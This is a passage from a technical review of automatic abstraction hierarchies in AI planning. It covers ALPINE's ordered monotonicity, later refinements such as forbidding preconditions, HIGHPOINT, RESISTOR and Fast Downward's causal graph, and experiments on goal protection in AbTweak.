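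On the 197 problems that had a solution, PRODIGY was significantly slower with the ABSTRIPS hierarchy than with ALPINE's or with none (p = 0.000 for both). It was not significantly faster with ALPINE's hierarchy than with none. In this simple world, PRODIGY can undo most of its mistakes by adding more steps, so it seldom has to search very far.

On the hardest problems, PRODIGY's plans were on average 50% longer without a hierarchy than with ALPINE's. Plans were significantly shorter with either hierarchy than without one (p = 0.000), and shorter with ALPINE's hierarchy than with the ABSTRIPS hierarchy (p = 0.008). Knoblock's graph of plan lengths covers only the 153 problems that PRODIGY solved in all three configurations, so it leaves out 44 solvable problems on which at least one configuration failed.

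ALPINE clearly did better than ABSTRIPS in PRODIGY, but ordered monotonicity may not be the whole reason. ALPINE also fits its hierarchy to each problem, puts the boxes and the robot on different levels, and drops literals from the goal as well as from the preconditions. An experiment could isolate the effect of ordered monotonicity by rearranging ALPINE's levels just enough to violate the property, while keeping everything else the same. None of these experiments did this, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from ordered monotonicity.

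## Why the levels sometimes collapse into one, and later remedies

ALPINE found several levels in all the domains in Knoblock's experiments. In some other domains it finds only one, so the planner has to work on the full problem from the start. This outcome, known as collapse, happens when the arrows of the constraint graph form a loop through all the literals, because literals in a loop have to share a level. For example, ten literals in a chain, each with an arrow to the next, allow ten levels, but adding one arrow from the last literal back to the first leaves only one level.

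Sometimes one level is the right answer. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, describe a small domain with three facts, E1, E2 and E3, which operators can make true or false under these conditions:

- E1 can change only if exactly one of E2 and E3 is true.
- E2 can change only if E1 and E3 are both true or both false.
- E3 can change only if at least one of E1 and E2 is true.

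If all three facts are false and the goal is to have only E3 true, the shortest plan takes five steps: E2 on, E1 on, E3 on, E2 off, E1 off. Each fact depends on the other two, so the graph has arrows both ways between every pair. No better method could find more levels for the whole domain, because whichever facts we leave out, there is some state in which the planner can change one of them only by first changing a fact that we kept. For example, if we leave out E3 and all three facts are false, the planner can't make E3 true without changing E2.

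In other domains the method causes the loop. According to Knoblock, the operators may describe the domain too coarsely, or the algorithm may draw arrows that ordered monotonicity doesn't require.

### A stack of three blocks

In the blocks world, a robot moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block only if nothing is on top, and it can put the block on the table or on another block with nothing on top. In Knoblock's example, the goal is to have A on B, B on C, and C on the table. Suppose C starts on top of A, with A and B on the table.

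The sensible approach is to build the stack from the bottom up. Knoblock puts the conditions on C at the top level, those on B in the middle and those on A at the bottom. The planner adds one step at each level, first moving C to the table, then B onto C, and finally A onto B. No step disturbs a block already in place.

ALPINE can't find this hierarchy, because the constraint graph contains the following loop:

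- B on C → A on B, because the robot can't move B while A is on it
- A on B → C on A, because the robot can't move A while C is on it
- C on A → B on C, because the robot can't move C while B is on it

Each arrow stands for work the planner might have to do in some state. But in this problem, C is already on the table by the time the planner deals with A, so the planner doesn't need to take C off A again. ALPINE still draws the second arrow because it analyzes how the operators could affect each other in general, not what happens in the states the plan goes through.

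Knoblock suggested working in the opposite direction, with the planner starting from no constraints. Whenever a step changed something at a higher level, the planner would stop, use explanation-based learning to find the cause, and add a constraint to prevent the same violation in future. All the resulting constraints would be necessary, but there might not be enough of them to guarantee ordered monotonicity.

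Strictly speaking, the bottom-up hierarchy also lacks the property. Knoblock argues that the planner never *needs* to undo anything at a higher level, but his formal definition covers every refinement, including pointless ones. For example, before moving A, the planner could put C back on A and then take it off again. Taking C off counts as justified because it clears A, which the robot has to do before it can move A. Putting C on A counts as justified because it makes taking C off possible. Both steps change the position of C, which belongs to the top level, so this refinement violates the definition.

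### The same problem in different words

The number of levels can also depend on how the operators are written. In the Tower of Hanoi, ALPINE produces one level per disk if each move or each disk has its own operator, but only one level if a single "move disk" operator covers them all.

The extended version of ALPINE restores the levels by filling in the disk sizes first, a step called partial evaluation. This step creates extra classes of literals, and to limit their number, Knoblock proposes filling in only some types of object. In the machine shop, for example, filling in just the parts would be enough to put different parts on different levels.

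Partial evaluation doesn't help when all the detail is in one literal. Bergmann and Wilke give the example of a counter that an operator increases by 1, so getting from 0 to 8 takes eight steps. A single literal holds the counter's value, so we can only drop the whole problem or keep all of it.

They would instead replace the exact value with "low" (0 to 3), "medium" (4 to 7) or "high" (8 to 11). The abstract plan then has two steps, from low to medium and from medium to high, and each becomes a four-step problem at the lower level. With ten choices per step, the planner has to search at most 2 × 10⁴ (20,000) sequences at that level instead of 10⁸ (100 million).

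The disadvantage is that a person has to supply the abstract vocabulary and the rules for translating states into it. Knoblock's proofs also no longer apply, since they cover only hierarchies built by dropping literals. Bergmann and Wilke accept the extra work. They concede that an expert might find a description of the counter that suits ordinary hierarchical planning. But a description also has to be easy to understand and maintain, and they doubt that one description can always meet both needs.

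### Preconditions that nobody can restore

Fink and Yang kept Knoblock's way of dropping literals but looked for arrows that the property doesn't require. In their example, a robot needs two keys to unlock a safe, but whenever it picks up one key from the floor, it loses the other.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up key 1 | keys not in safe | have key 1; do not have key 2 |
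| Pick up key 2 | keys not in safe | have key 2; do not have key 1 |
| Unlock the safe | have key 1; have key 2 | safe unlocked |
| Open the safe | safe unlocked | safe open |
| Put the keys in the safe | safe open; have key 1; have key 2 | keys in safe |

The two keys share a level because picking up either one affects both. The other arrows form a loop:

have key → keys in safe → safe open → safe unlocked → have key

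ALPINE therefore finds a single level. The last arrow is there in case the planner has to fetch a key to unlock the safe. But a robot that is missing a key can never hold both, because fetching one means losing the other. It can unlock the safe only if it has had both keys from the start, so fetching a key never helps and the arrow is unnecessary.

Fink and Yang call such a precondition forbidding. A precondition l of an operator α is forbidding if no correct plan that starts in a state without l contains α. They keep the rule that all effects of an operator share a level, but apply the rule about preconditions only to those that are not forbidding. In the example, this removes the arrows to the keys from "safe unlocked" and "keys in safe", which leaves four levels:

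| Level | Literals |
|---|---|
| 3 | have key 1; have key 2 |
| 2 | keys in safe |
| 1 | safe open |
| 0 | safe unlocked |

One weakness of the example is that no operator takes the keys out of the safe. No planner can therefore achieve "keys not in safe", and the ordinary precondition rule already allows it to be ignored. The loop closes only because ALPINE treats a literal and its negation as one fact, and putting the keys away can change that fact. Fink's thesis has a cleaner version that uses one variable for each key's position (in the robot's hands, on the floor or in the safe). Putting the keys away now changes their positions and requires an open safe, so the loop is key position → safe open → safe unlocked → key position. Removing the last arrow gives three levels.

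To find forbidding preconditions, Fink and Yang use two colors. For each operator, the algorithm does the following:

1. Paint all the operator's preconditions black.
2. For each black precondition, look for an operator that achieves it without negating any other black precondition. If there is one, paint the precondition white.
3. If anything turned white, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

For the operator that puts the keys in the safe, "safe open" turns white because opening the safe doesn't affect the keys. The two keys stay black because picking up either one means losing the other.

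When the algorithm stops, any operator that achieves a black precondition negates another black one. Once one black precondition is false, they can never all become true together, so every black precondition is forbidding. The algorithm may miss some forbidding preconditions and leave them white, but this error is harmless because it leaves an unnecessary arrow in the graph and never removes a necessary one.

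A planner can settle some of the white cases. If it finds a plan that starts without the precondition and ends with all the operator's preconditions true, the precondition isn't forbidding. For the rest, Fink offers three choices: draw the arrow and perhaps lose a level, ask an expert, or leave the arrow out until planning shows it is necessary. The last choice gives more levels at first, but the hierarchy may lack ordered monotonicity until the planner finds the missing arrows.

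### One domain or one problem

Fink and Yang state as a theorem that a hierarchy is ordered if and only if it satisfies their two restrictions, so nobody can relax the restrictions any further. This seems to conflict with the blocks world. The robot can always clear a block, so no precondition about a block in the way is forbidding, but the restrictions still allow only one level. Yet building from the bottom up works well for the stack of three.

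This is because the theorem concerns whole domains. To prove that the restrictions are necessary, Fink takes any hierarchy that violates one of them and constructs a problem on which it fails. We can do the same here by starting with C on A again and making the goal only to have A on B. The goal doesn't mention C, so the abstract plan is empty. At the lowest level, the robot has to move C before it can move A, and moving C changes a literal at the top level. The bottom-up levels therefore fail for this goal, although they work for the first one from the same starting position.

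Finding the bottom-up levels would therefore require more information about the individual problem. ALPINE's problem-specific algorithm considers the goal, but it doesn't track the blocks through the plan to see which could still be in the way.

The proof also covers slightly less than the theorem. Fink and Yang refer readers to the thesis, where Fink proves the result for "semi-ordered" hierarchies, a looser kind. His proof that the restrictions are necessary applies only to domains in which a problem may start in any state. If some starting states are impossible, the problem that would expose a bad hierarchy may never arise.

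### Stricter tests for useless steps

Putting C on A and taking it off again counts as justified only because Knoblock's test for useless steps is weak. Fink distinguishes four grades of justification, and Knoblock's is the weakest. A plan that passes one grade in this table also passes all the grades above it.

| Grade | What the plan must satisfy | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backward justified | Every step supplies something that the goal or a later justified step needs | To get a full cup: fill the cup, fill a glass, empty the glass |
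| Well-justified | Removing any single step spoils the plan | To get a cup of hot water from a hot kettle: pour the water into the cup, heat the cup |
| Greedily justified | Removing any step, followed by the steps that this makes impossible, spoils the plan | To get a cup of hot water: fill the cup, empty it, fill it again, heat it |
| Perfectly justified | Removing any group of steps spoils the plan | Any of the above |

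The extra moves of block C meet the second grade but not the third. If we remove only the step that puts C on A, the robot can no longer take C off A, but if we remove both steps, the plan still works.

Programs can clean up a plan to any of the first three grades in polynomial time. For the strictest grade, Fink shows that even deciding whether a plan has a group of removable steps is NP-complete, so no known method does this in polynomial time for every plan. He proves this by translating logical formulas into plans so that a plan has removable steps exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

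A stricter grade of justification can produce more levels because ordered monotonicity then has to hold for fewer plans. Fink's example is a person who wants a good credit history. Making regular payments on a loan achieves this, but it requires having a loan, and getting a loan requires a good credit history. The two literals form a loop and share a level. Anyone who takes out a loan for this purpose already has a good credit history, so the payments are unnecessary. Such a plan can be backward justified but never well-justified. If we consider only well-justified plans, we can put "having a loan" above "good credit history".

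Semi-ordered hierarchies also allow a refinement to include inserted steps that change higher-level literals, provided that the plan still works after the planner deletes all of those steps together. Fink proves that the planner can then remove anything else that no longer serves a purpose and end up with an ordered refinement. For example, the planner might turn a switch on, off and on again when the abstract plan only turns it on. Deleting the extra steps restores the abstract plan's sequence, so the planner can continue to the next level. The protection now depends partly on the planner, because it has to delete the steps.

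Knoblock agreed that stricter justification rules out odd plans that achieve a condition, undo it and achieve it again, but he was not convinced that it would produce much better hierarchies than ALPINE's. The loan example shows that stricter justification can produce more levels, but it does not show that planning is faster. The planner also has to clean up its plan at every level, and Fink acknowledges that this may slow it down considerably with the stricter grades.

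Knowing which arrows a stricter grade makes unnecessary is also hard, because it depends on every justified plan in the domain. Fink proposes starting with only the rule that an operator's effects share a level. Whenever a plan reveals a missing arrow, the planner adds it and starts again from the top, which can happen at most once for each precondition of each operator. Some necessary arrows may never be found, but Fink argues that these cause no trouble in the planner's usual tasks. This is reasonable if the goal is faster planning, but a missing arrow could still cause trouble in an unusual task.

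### Choosing primary effects automatically

ALPINE relies on a person to mark which effects of an operator are primary, meaning that the planner may use the operator to achieve them. Fink shows how much this choice can matter with a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the player may also move two disks at once if one lies directly on the other. One new operator moves the small and medium disks together, so their positions must share a level. Another does the same for the medium and large disks, which puts all three disks in one level. If only the larger disk's move is marked as primary in each new operator, the hierarchy has its usual three levels again.

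Fink's algorithm chooses the primary effects itself and tries to get as many levels as possible. It deals first with operators that have one effect, then with those that have two, and so on, and a user can fix some of the choices beforehand. There are two requirements:

- Every achievable value of a variable must be a primary effect of some operator. Otherwise the planner could never achieve it.
- Every operator must have a primary effect. Otherwise the planner could never use it.

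A planner can miss solutions even when these requirements hold. In Fink's fireplace example, the primary effect of the electric light is light and that of the fire is heat. This choice meets both requirements, but the planner still fails to light the room during a power cut. Fink therefore also works out further conditions under which a planner loses no solutions.

### The causal graph in later planners

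Modern planners still use a version of Knoblock's graph, now known as the causal graph. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) defines it with one node for each variable, such as the position of a parcel. An arrow runs from v to w if some operator that changes w also changes v or has a precondition on v. The arrows between preconditions and effects therefore point the opposite way from ALPINE's.

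Helmert uses this graph to restate Knoblock's result that an abstraction has ordered monotonicity if no path leads from a variable we keep to a variable we drop. In the world with rooms and light switches, an arrow runs from the robot's position to each switch, because the robot must be in the right room to use it. No arrow runs back, so we can keep the switches and drop the position.

Cycles are common in causal graphs. Helmert reports that if every variable can only be true or false, the trivial Movie domain is the only common planning benchmark without them. Cycles don't always collapse the levels into one, though. In his example, a truck and three cars deliver two parcels. Described with true-or-false facts, the problem has 35 variables and a tangled graph, but each cycle involves only facts about a single parcel or vehicle. Helmert's planner, Fast Downward, automatically combines these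 facts into six variables, one for each parcel and vehicle. This removes the cycles and leaves only arrows from vehicles to parcels.

Many problems still have cycles after this step, and sometimes one strongly connected component contains the whole graph. Fast Downward then breaks the cycles by ignoring some preconditions. Within each component, it gives every arrow a weight equal to the number of operators or rules that produce it. It puts the variable whose incoming arrows have the lowest total weight at the lowest level, then repeats this with the remaining variables. It then deletes the arrows that run from a higher variable to a lower one. In one benchmark, this means ignoring that a truck has to be at a place to use up the fuel there. Helmert considers this a small loss, since using up fuel is seldom useful.

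The resulting hierarchy no longer has ordered monotonicity, but Fast Downward doesn't refine an abstract plan. It searches through states of the full problem and uses the simplified problem only to estimate how far each state is from the goal. A bad simplification makes the estimates worse and may slow the search, but it can't make the final plan incorrect. In Helmert's view, useful hierarchies rarely have ordered monotonicity, and his method makes it a "nice-to-have" rather than a necessity. Fast Downward won the main non-optimizing track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. However, it doesn't help somebody who wants to settle an abstract plan first and know that the details won't change it.

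*Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* (2014) similarly uses the causal graph, cutting out cycle-free pieces and using the smaller problems to guide a search. According to *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014), many papers still use Knoblock's definition and the idea that each strongly connected component should become a level. That paper also discusses problems whose graph is a single component, so no good hierarchy can be built from it. *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (2014) traces the graph from ALPINE to planners that use its structure to identify problems they can solve quickly.

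### Recent work on automatic abstraction

Work from 2025 and 2026 still automates abstraction, but with aims other than ordered monotonicity. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning with Baggable Types* (2025) addresses generalized planning, in which one solution has to cover a whole family of problems. Its method produces abstractions that are proven sound and complete. These properties relate what is possible in the abstract problem to what is possible in the detailed one, but they don't ensure that every way of filling in the detail leaves the abstract facts unchanged.

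*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write the abstract domain instead of deriving it from dependencies. The model receives a planning domain, a problem and a description of what the abstraction is for. This procedure doesn't ensure ordered monotonicity. But if the resulting abstraction only drops literals, one could test it against Knoblock's restrictions, because they depend on the operators and the levels, not on how the levels were chosen.

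Two other methods start from dependencies. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the idea to problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes. It identifies which variables cause a property of interest and builds a simpler model from them. The experiments measure how much performance a decision-maker loses by using the simpler model. The method must first analyze the entire original model, which takes a lot of computation, whereas ALPINE only reads the list of operators.

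*Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes planning with only the variables that matter in a given context. To find them, a program samples values for one set of variables and checks whether they affect another set later. This can work without a written list of preconditions and effects, but it can miss rare interactions. If one variable affects another in only one state in a thousand, 100 random samples will miss the connection about 90% of the time. ALPINE would draw an arrow for that interaction if it appeared anywhere in the relevant operators, however rarely it occurred.

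## Abstract plans that cannot be refined, and the cost of protecting them

Suppose a robot has to take a box to another room, and ALPINE has put the positions of the boxes on the top level, above the keys and locks. The planner chooses a route for the box. It then moves down a level, plans how the robot will reach the box and fetch keys, and finds a door on the route that no key opens. None of these details changed the route, so ordered monotonicity held. The planner still has to discard the route and its work on the keys, then go back to the top level to find another route. The next route may go through the same door, because the top level doesn't include locks.

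David Smith and Mark Peot criticized Knoblock's method on this point in 1992. *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation* (Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 1996) describes Smith and Peot's example, in which a planner has to shape, drill and paint an object from stock. It can shape or drill any object, but it can paint only steel ones. The three operations don't affect each other, so ALPINE's constraints allow the three goals in any order, and ALPINE puts painting at the bottom. The planner therefore picks an object to shape, plans to drill it, and finds out only at the lowest level whether it is steel. If only one of 100 objects is steel and the planner picks at random, it tries about 50 wrong ones first. With painting at the top, it would start with the steel object.

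A planner chooses an object by binding a variable, which means giving a value to a variable in an operator's template. It can bind a variable in an abstract plan before it reaches the conditions that determine which values will work. Ordered monotonicity doesn't prevent the planner from choosing the wrong object this way, because the wrong choice doesn't undo anything the abstract plan has achieved.

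Knoblock (1994) acknowledged that abstract plans with no refinement can slow a planner down, but maintained that abstraction still improves performance considerably overall. His experiments with PRODIGY support this for the domains he tested. Bacchus and Yang argue that those domains were favorable because ALPINE's hierarchies for the Tower of Hanoi, the machine shop and an extended version of the STRIPS robot world also have the downward refinement property, which means a planner can refine every abstract plan for a solvable problem. Their claim about the robot world seems too strong if they mean the version with keys, since a route there can lead through a door that won't open. Still, their analysis suggests that ordered monotonicity was not the only reason for ALPINE's good results.

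### When dead ends cost the most

Bacchus and Yang also worked out how much search these dead ends cause, first in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992) and later in more detail. Their model treats the search as a tree in which each plan has B possible refinements at the next level down. The planner can refine each of those further with probability p, so there are no dead ends when p is 1.

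Now suppose the planner enters a part of the tree that contains no full solution. The expected work of searching a dead part that starts at level i is

W(i) = m·bᵏ + pB·W(i − 1), with W(0) = 0

where m is the number of steps in the plan at level i, b is the number of choices per step, and k is the number of steps it takes to fill each gap. The first term is the work of refining this one plan. The second is there because, with probability p, the planner succeeds and then has to search all B of the plans below.

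The important quantity is pB. A dead part with four levels contains an average of 1 + pB + (pB)² + (pB)³ plans. With B = 10 and p = 0.05, the average is fewer than two, because the planner detects nearly every dead end immediately. With p = 0.5, the average is 156.

The total also depends on how many dead ends the planner enters. If g of a plan's B refinements lead to a full solution, the planner tries (B − g)/(g + 1) dead ends on average before it finds a good refinement. There are few dead ends when p is close to 1, and many when p is below 1/B, but those each take little work. The search is hardest in between, where dead ends are common and deep. Bacchus and Yang found that most real hierarchies with dead ends fall in this middle range, because B is usually large and p is rarely as low as 1/B.

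This qualifies the earlier result that more levels mean less search. In the middle region, the amount of search includes a factor of roughly pB for each level, so an extra level can add more work than it saves. If the problem has no solution, however, a high p is the worst case, because the planner refines nearly every abstract plan almost to the bottom level before it fails.

The order of the levels also affects how many plans the planner examines. Suppose that B is 10, and that the planner can fill in one set of details for 20% of plans and another set for 80%. In a dead part of the tree with three levels, the planner examines an average of 1 + 2 + 16 = 19 plans if it fills in the harder details first, and 1 + 8 + 16 = 25 if it fills in the easier ones first. It is usually better for the chance of success to be higher at lower levels, so that plans fail before the planner has put much work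 into them.

### HIGHPOINT

Bacchus and Yang used these results in HIGHPOINT, a program that starts from ALPINE's constraint graph and chooses among the hierarchies it allows. All of these have ordered monotonicity, so HIGHPOINT keeps that property and tries to reduce the number of dead ends as well. It works as follows:

1. It runs ALPINE to get the groups of literals that have to share a level and the arrows between the groups.
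2. For each pair of groups X and Y where X may be above Y, it estimates how often a plan at X's level will survive when the literals in Y come back.
3. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold in every order that the arrows allow, it merges the two groups into one level.
4. It sorts the remaining groups. Where the arrows leave a choice, it arranges them so that the chance of success rises on the way down.

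HIGHPOINT makes its estimate by picking random pairs of operators that could follow one another in an abstract plan. For each pair, it runs a planner to try to get from the state after the first operator to the preconditions of the second within a time limit. The estimate is the share of attempts that succeed. For example, if the abstract plan moves boxes between rooms and the lower level adds the doors, the planner has to open the next door on the route, so the estimate is roughly the proportion of doors that open.

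One weakness is that this measures the chance of filling a single gap, but the model depends on the chance of refining a whole plan. If each gap has a 90% chance of being filled, independently of the others, a plan with ten gaps has about a 35% chance of being refined.

Bacchus and Yang compared the hierarchies from ALPINE and HIGHPOINT in three domains where they could adjust how often plans fail. The first was their domain of boxes and paired doors, in which the robot can pull or carry a box. When all the doors open, the two programs produce the same hierarchy. When some don't open, ALPINE still leaves the doors at the bottom, while HIGHPOINT puts them directly below the positions of the boxes, so the planner checks the doors before it works out how to attach or load each box. On problems of one fixed length, the planner was almost twice as fast with HIGHPOINT's hierarchy, and the advantage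 grew with the length of the solution.

In the second domain, the task is to print files, but most of the computers and printers are out of reach of a power outlet. HIGHPOINT merged "power on" and "plugged in" into one level, and the planner was more than three times as fast as with ALPINE's levels. In the third, the task is to fly cargo through a series of airports, few of which can transfer it between terminals. Here the planner was about four times as fast.

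HIGHPOINT got this last and largest gain by removing the abstraction. It merged the airports and terminals into one level, so the only facts left above them were ones that never change. Although ALPINE's levels were ordered monotonic, they made planning worse. Bacchus and Yang acknowledge that a planner does better in this domain without a hierarchy.

HIGHPOINT takes much longer than ALPINE to build a hierarchy because it solves many small planning problems to make its estimates. In these tests, the time saved in planning made up for the extra time after a few problems, or after a single problem if it was long enough.

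### Ranking conditions by difficulty

Bundy and colleagues looked for a less computationally intensive way to identify conditions that are likely to cause trouble. Their program, RESISTOR, calculates each literal's difficulty from the operators alone, without solving any planning problems, and puts the most difficult literals at the top of the hierarchy.

The calculation treats difficulty like electrical resistance. An operator needs all its preconditions, so their difficulties add up, as with resistors in series. A literal that several operators can achieve is easier to achieve, as with resistors in parallel. Writing C for difficulty, we have

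C(α) = the sum of C(q) over all preconditions q of operator α

1/C(p) = 1 + the sum of 1/C(α) over all operators α that achieve p

The 1 in the second equation allows for the chance that p holds at the start. RESISTOR begins with every difficulty at 1 and repeats the calculation until the values converge.

The printing domain shows how this works. Plugging in a device has two preconditions that no operator can change: there has to be an outlet, and the cable has to reach it. Each has a difficulty of 1, so the operator has a difficulty of 2, and "plugged in" gets 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.667. Turning on a device requires it to be plugged in and in working order, which adds up to 1.667, so "power on" gets 0.625. In the same way, "file loaded" gets 0.619 and "file printed" gets 0.795. The three programs therefore produce different levels (leaving out the facts that never change, which all three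 put at the top):

| Position | ALPINE | HIGHPOINT | RESISTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | file printed | file printed | file printed |
| Second | file loaded | file loaded | plugged in |
| Third | power on | power on; plugged in | power on |
| Fourth | plugged in | (none) | file loaded |

RESISTOR's hierarchy breaks the precondition rule because turning on a device requires it to be plugged in, and "plugged in" is on a higher level than "power on". When the planner refines a plan to print a file, it has to turn on the printer, which may require plugging it in. This inserted step changes a literal on a higher level, so the hierarchy is not ordered monotonic.

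Yet RESISTOR's hierarchy gave the best results in this domain. Bundy and colleagues ran 30 problems with one to three files and up to ten computers, only one of which was within reach of an outlet. With ALPINE's hierarchy, the planner often chose a computer, loaded the file and turned on the power before finding that the computer couldn't be plugged in. It backtracked much less with HIGHPOINT's and RESISTOR's, and RESISTOR's was slightly better on the larger problems.

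RESISTOR also did best on Smith and Peot's example, with one steel object among 100 to 200 in stock. Painting has one more precondition than shaping or drilling, so RESISTOR puts it on a higher level. HIGHPOINT avoided ALPINE's bad order by merging all three goals into one level, which left no useful abstraction. RESISTOR kept two levels, and the planner searched considerably less than with HIGHPOINT.

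The differences were much smaller for the robot with boxes. With two doors locked, the planner searched the following numbers of nodes on average:

| Steps in the plan | ALPINE | HIGHPOINT | RESISTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 27.3 |
| 6 | 162.9 | 160.3 | 159.3 |
| 8 | 775.1 | 752.7 | 751.7 |
| 10 | 1,729.8 | 1,654.9 | 1,653.9 |

ALPINE and the others differed by less than 5% in nodes, but by more in time (39 seconds against 29 for the eight-step plans). The difference came entirely from a few problems with a lot of backtracking. Bacchus and Yang had reported a nearly twofold gain in a similar domain, but theirs had two doors between neighboring rooms. Bundy and colleagues' domain, with the two doors locked, had only one path between any two rooms, so the planner probably had fewer wrong routes to choose.

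RESISTOR took less than a second to build each hierarchy, while HIGHPOINT took between 8 and 22 seconds. But RESISTOR uses only the operators, so it produced the same levels for the robot's domain whether every door could be opened or most were locked. HIGHPOINT produced different levels for the two cases.

### Protecting the abstract plan during the search

ALPINE, HIGHPOINT and RESISTOR all choose the levels before planning starts. The planner AbTweak, introduced in *ABTWEAK* (Yang and Tenenberg, 1990), takes any levels it is given and can protect the abstract plan while it fills in the detail.

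AbTweak keeps track of the links in the abstract plan. A step α is linked to a step β if α establishes a precondition of β, and to the goal if α establishes part of the goal. If an inserted step breaks one of these links, AbTweak abandons that refinement and tries another.

For example, when the robot moves into room C, it trips a sensor that turns off the light in B. The abstract plan is to turn on switch B and then switch C, with a link from turning on switch B to the goal. Inserting the move into C after this step breaks the link, so AbTweak drops the refinement. A planner without protection could send the robot back to turn on switch B again. This would reach the goal, but protection rules it out too, because a different step would now establish "switch B on". AbTweak has to find the plan that turns on switch C first.

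AbTweak can safely abandon refinements like this because of the monotonic property, which holds for any assignment of levels. If a problem has a solution, some series of refinements from the top level down to level 0 keeps the links of each abstract plan. AbTweak can therefore reject every refinement that breaks a link and still find a solution.

Ordered monotonicity applies to every refinement, not just one series of them, so a planner with an ordered monotonic hierarchy never has to check for broken links. With other hierarchies, AbTweak has to check for them and may reject many refinements before it finds one that works.

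### How much to protect

AbTweak can leave two steps of a plan unordered until there is a reason to put one first. This complicates protection because two unordered steps may both have a link for the same literal. Woods, Yang and Tenenberg, in *Evaluating the Utility of Goal Protection and Search Strategies in Abstract Planning*, distinguish strong protection, which preserves every such link, from weak protection, which requires only that at least one be preserved.

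The strong version can reject every solution to a problem. Suppose that each of the robot's two switches also turns on a lamp in the hall, and that the goal is to have both switches and the lamp on. At the upper level the two steps are unordered, so each has a link to the goal for "lamp on". At the lower level the robot can't be in both rooms at once, so one step has to come first. The later step makes "lamp on" true again, which breaks the earlier step's link. The strong version therefore rejects both orders. The weak version accepts both, because the later step's link is intact.

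Woods and colleagues therefore used the weak version in their tests, in two forms. The cautious form waits until a step definitely breaks a link. The early form acts as soon as a step might break one, even if the planner hasn't yet chosen the object involved. For example, a robot might pick up a cup in order to put it on a table, and the planner might insert a step between the two in which the robot picks up an unspecified object. If the robot can hold only one thing, this step will break the link whatever the object turns out to be, even if it is the cup itself, so there is no point in waiting. The early form is safe only for literals that can be true of just one object at a time. It always required less search than the cautious form.

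### Dividing the search between plans

A planner that protects its abstract plan also needs a way to decide when to abandon it. This is hard because the planner can always add more steps, so its search for a refinement may never end. If it commits to an abstract plan that has no refinement, it may never try another. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods (1995), in *On the Implementation and Evaluation of AbTweak*, point out that this can happen even in a hierarchy with ordered monotonicity.

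AbTweak avoids the problem by alternating between refining existing plans and looking for new ones at higher levels. Breadth-first search gives neither priority, while a strategy called Left-Wedge gives priority to more detailed plans but still spends some time on abstract ones. Both strategies eventually find a solution if there is one.

### Tests with three disks

Woods and colleagues tested protection on the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, using the early form of the weak version. With one disk on each level, there are six possible hierarchies. The table gives the number of partial plans, or nodes, that AbTweak examined:

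| Disks from top level to bottom | Breadth-first, unprotected | Breadth-first, protected | Left-Wedge, unprotected | Left-Wedge, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large, medium, small | 471 | 471 | 57 | 57 |
| large, small, medium | 1,112 | 729 | 828 | 531 |
| medium, large, small | 550 | 149 | 1,009 | 78 |
| medium, small, large | 918 | 636 | 5,170 | 2,672 |
| small, large, medium | 1,771 | 904 | 168 | 5,232 |
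| small, medium, large | 3,142 | unsolved after 6,000 | 963 | unsolved after 6,000 |

With breadth-first search, the underlying planner needed 379 nodes without any abstraction. Abstraction alone increased that number in all six hierarchies, and adding protection brought it below 379 in only one, where it fell from 550 to 149.

The first row is the hierarchy that ALPINE produces. Protection makes no difference there because the hierarchy is ordered monotonic, so no refinement can break a link. ALPINE's hierarchy needed the fewest nodes in every column except breadth-first search with protection. The best result in that column, 149 nodes, came from a hierarchy that is not ordered monotonic, since moving the large disk may require moving the medium one, which is on a higher level. Yang and colleagues suggest that a good hierarchy leads to few broken links, and by that measure ALPINE's is perfect.

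Protection did worst with the small disk at the top of the abstraction hierarchy and the large one at the bottom. The simplest abstract plan moves the small disk straight to its goal, and no refinement of this plan can keep its links. Woods and colleagues report that the fourth abstract plan the planner finds is the first that can be refined with its links intact. A protected planner has to reject every refinement of the first three, while an unprotected planner can repair one of them, and it solved the problem in 3,142 nodes.

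Woods and colleagues conclude that protection helps in good hierarchies and "dramatically decreases search efficiency" in bad ones. They count the hierarchies in the first three rows of the table as good and those in the last three as bad. The table supports their claim about good hierarchies, but their claim about bad ones is too strong. Protection reduced the search in two of the three bad hierarchies with breadth-first search, and in one with Left-Wedge.

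They also mislabel one of their averages. They report an average of 450 nodes for the good hierarchies with breadth-first search and protection, and compare it with 711 for "the other three hierarchies" without protection. The table shows that 711 is the unprotected average for the same good hierarchies, (471 + 1,112 + 550)/3. The bad ones average 1,944. The figure of 222 for Left-Wedge with protection is also for the good hierarchies. The comparison is therefore fairer than its description suggests, and it shows that protection reduced breadth-first search in the good hierarchies by 37%.

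### The price of checking

The later paper by Yang and colleagues also gives running times. In ALPINE's hierarchy, where no links could be broken, Left-Wedge examined 57 nodes with or without protection, but checking for broken links increased the time by a quarter, from 30.5 seconds to 38.2. With the medium disk at the top of the hierarchy and the large one below it, protection reduced the time from 1,470.5 seconds to 38.1.

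Yang and colleagues also designed a version of the puzzle in which none of the natural hierarchies has the downward refinement property. It has one small disk and two medium ones. A medium disk can't move to a peg that holds the other medium disk, but the player can move both together if they start on the same peg. An abstract plan that moves one medium disk to the goal peg on its own is a dead end, because the other can no longer get there. AbTweak with Left-Wedge examined the following numbers of nodes:

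| Disks from top level to bottom | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| medium, medium, small | 27 | 69 |
| small, medium, medium | 70 | 1,001 |
| medium, small, medium | 84 | 1,001 |

(The two figures are identical, so the planner may have stopped at a limit of 1,000.) Protection can therefore save a lot of search even when many abstract plans cannot be refined, because it stops the planner from trying to repair them.

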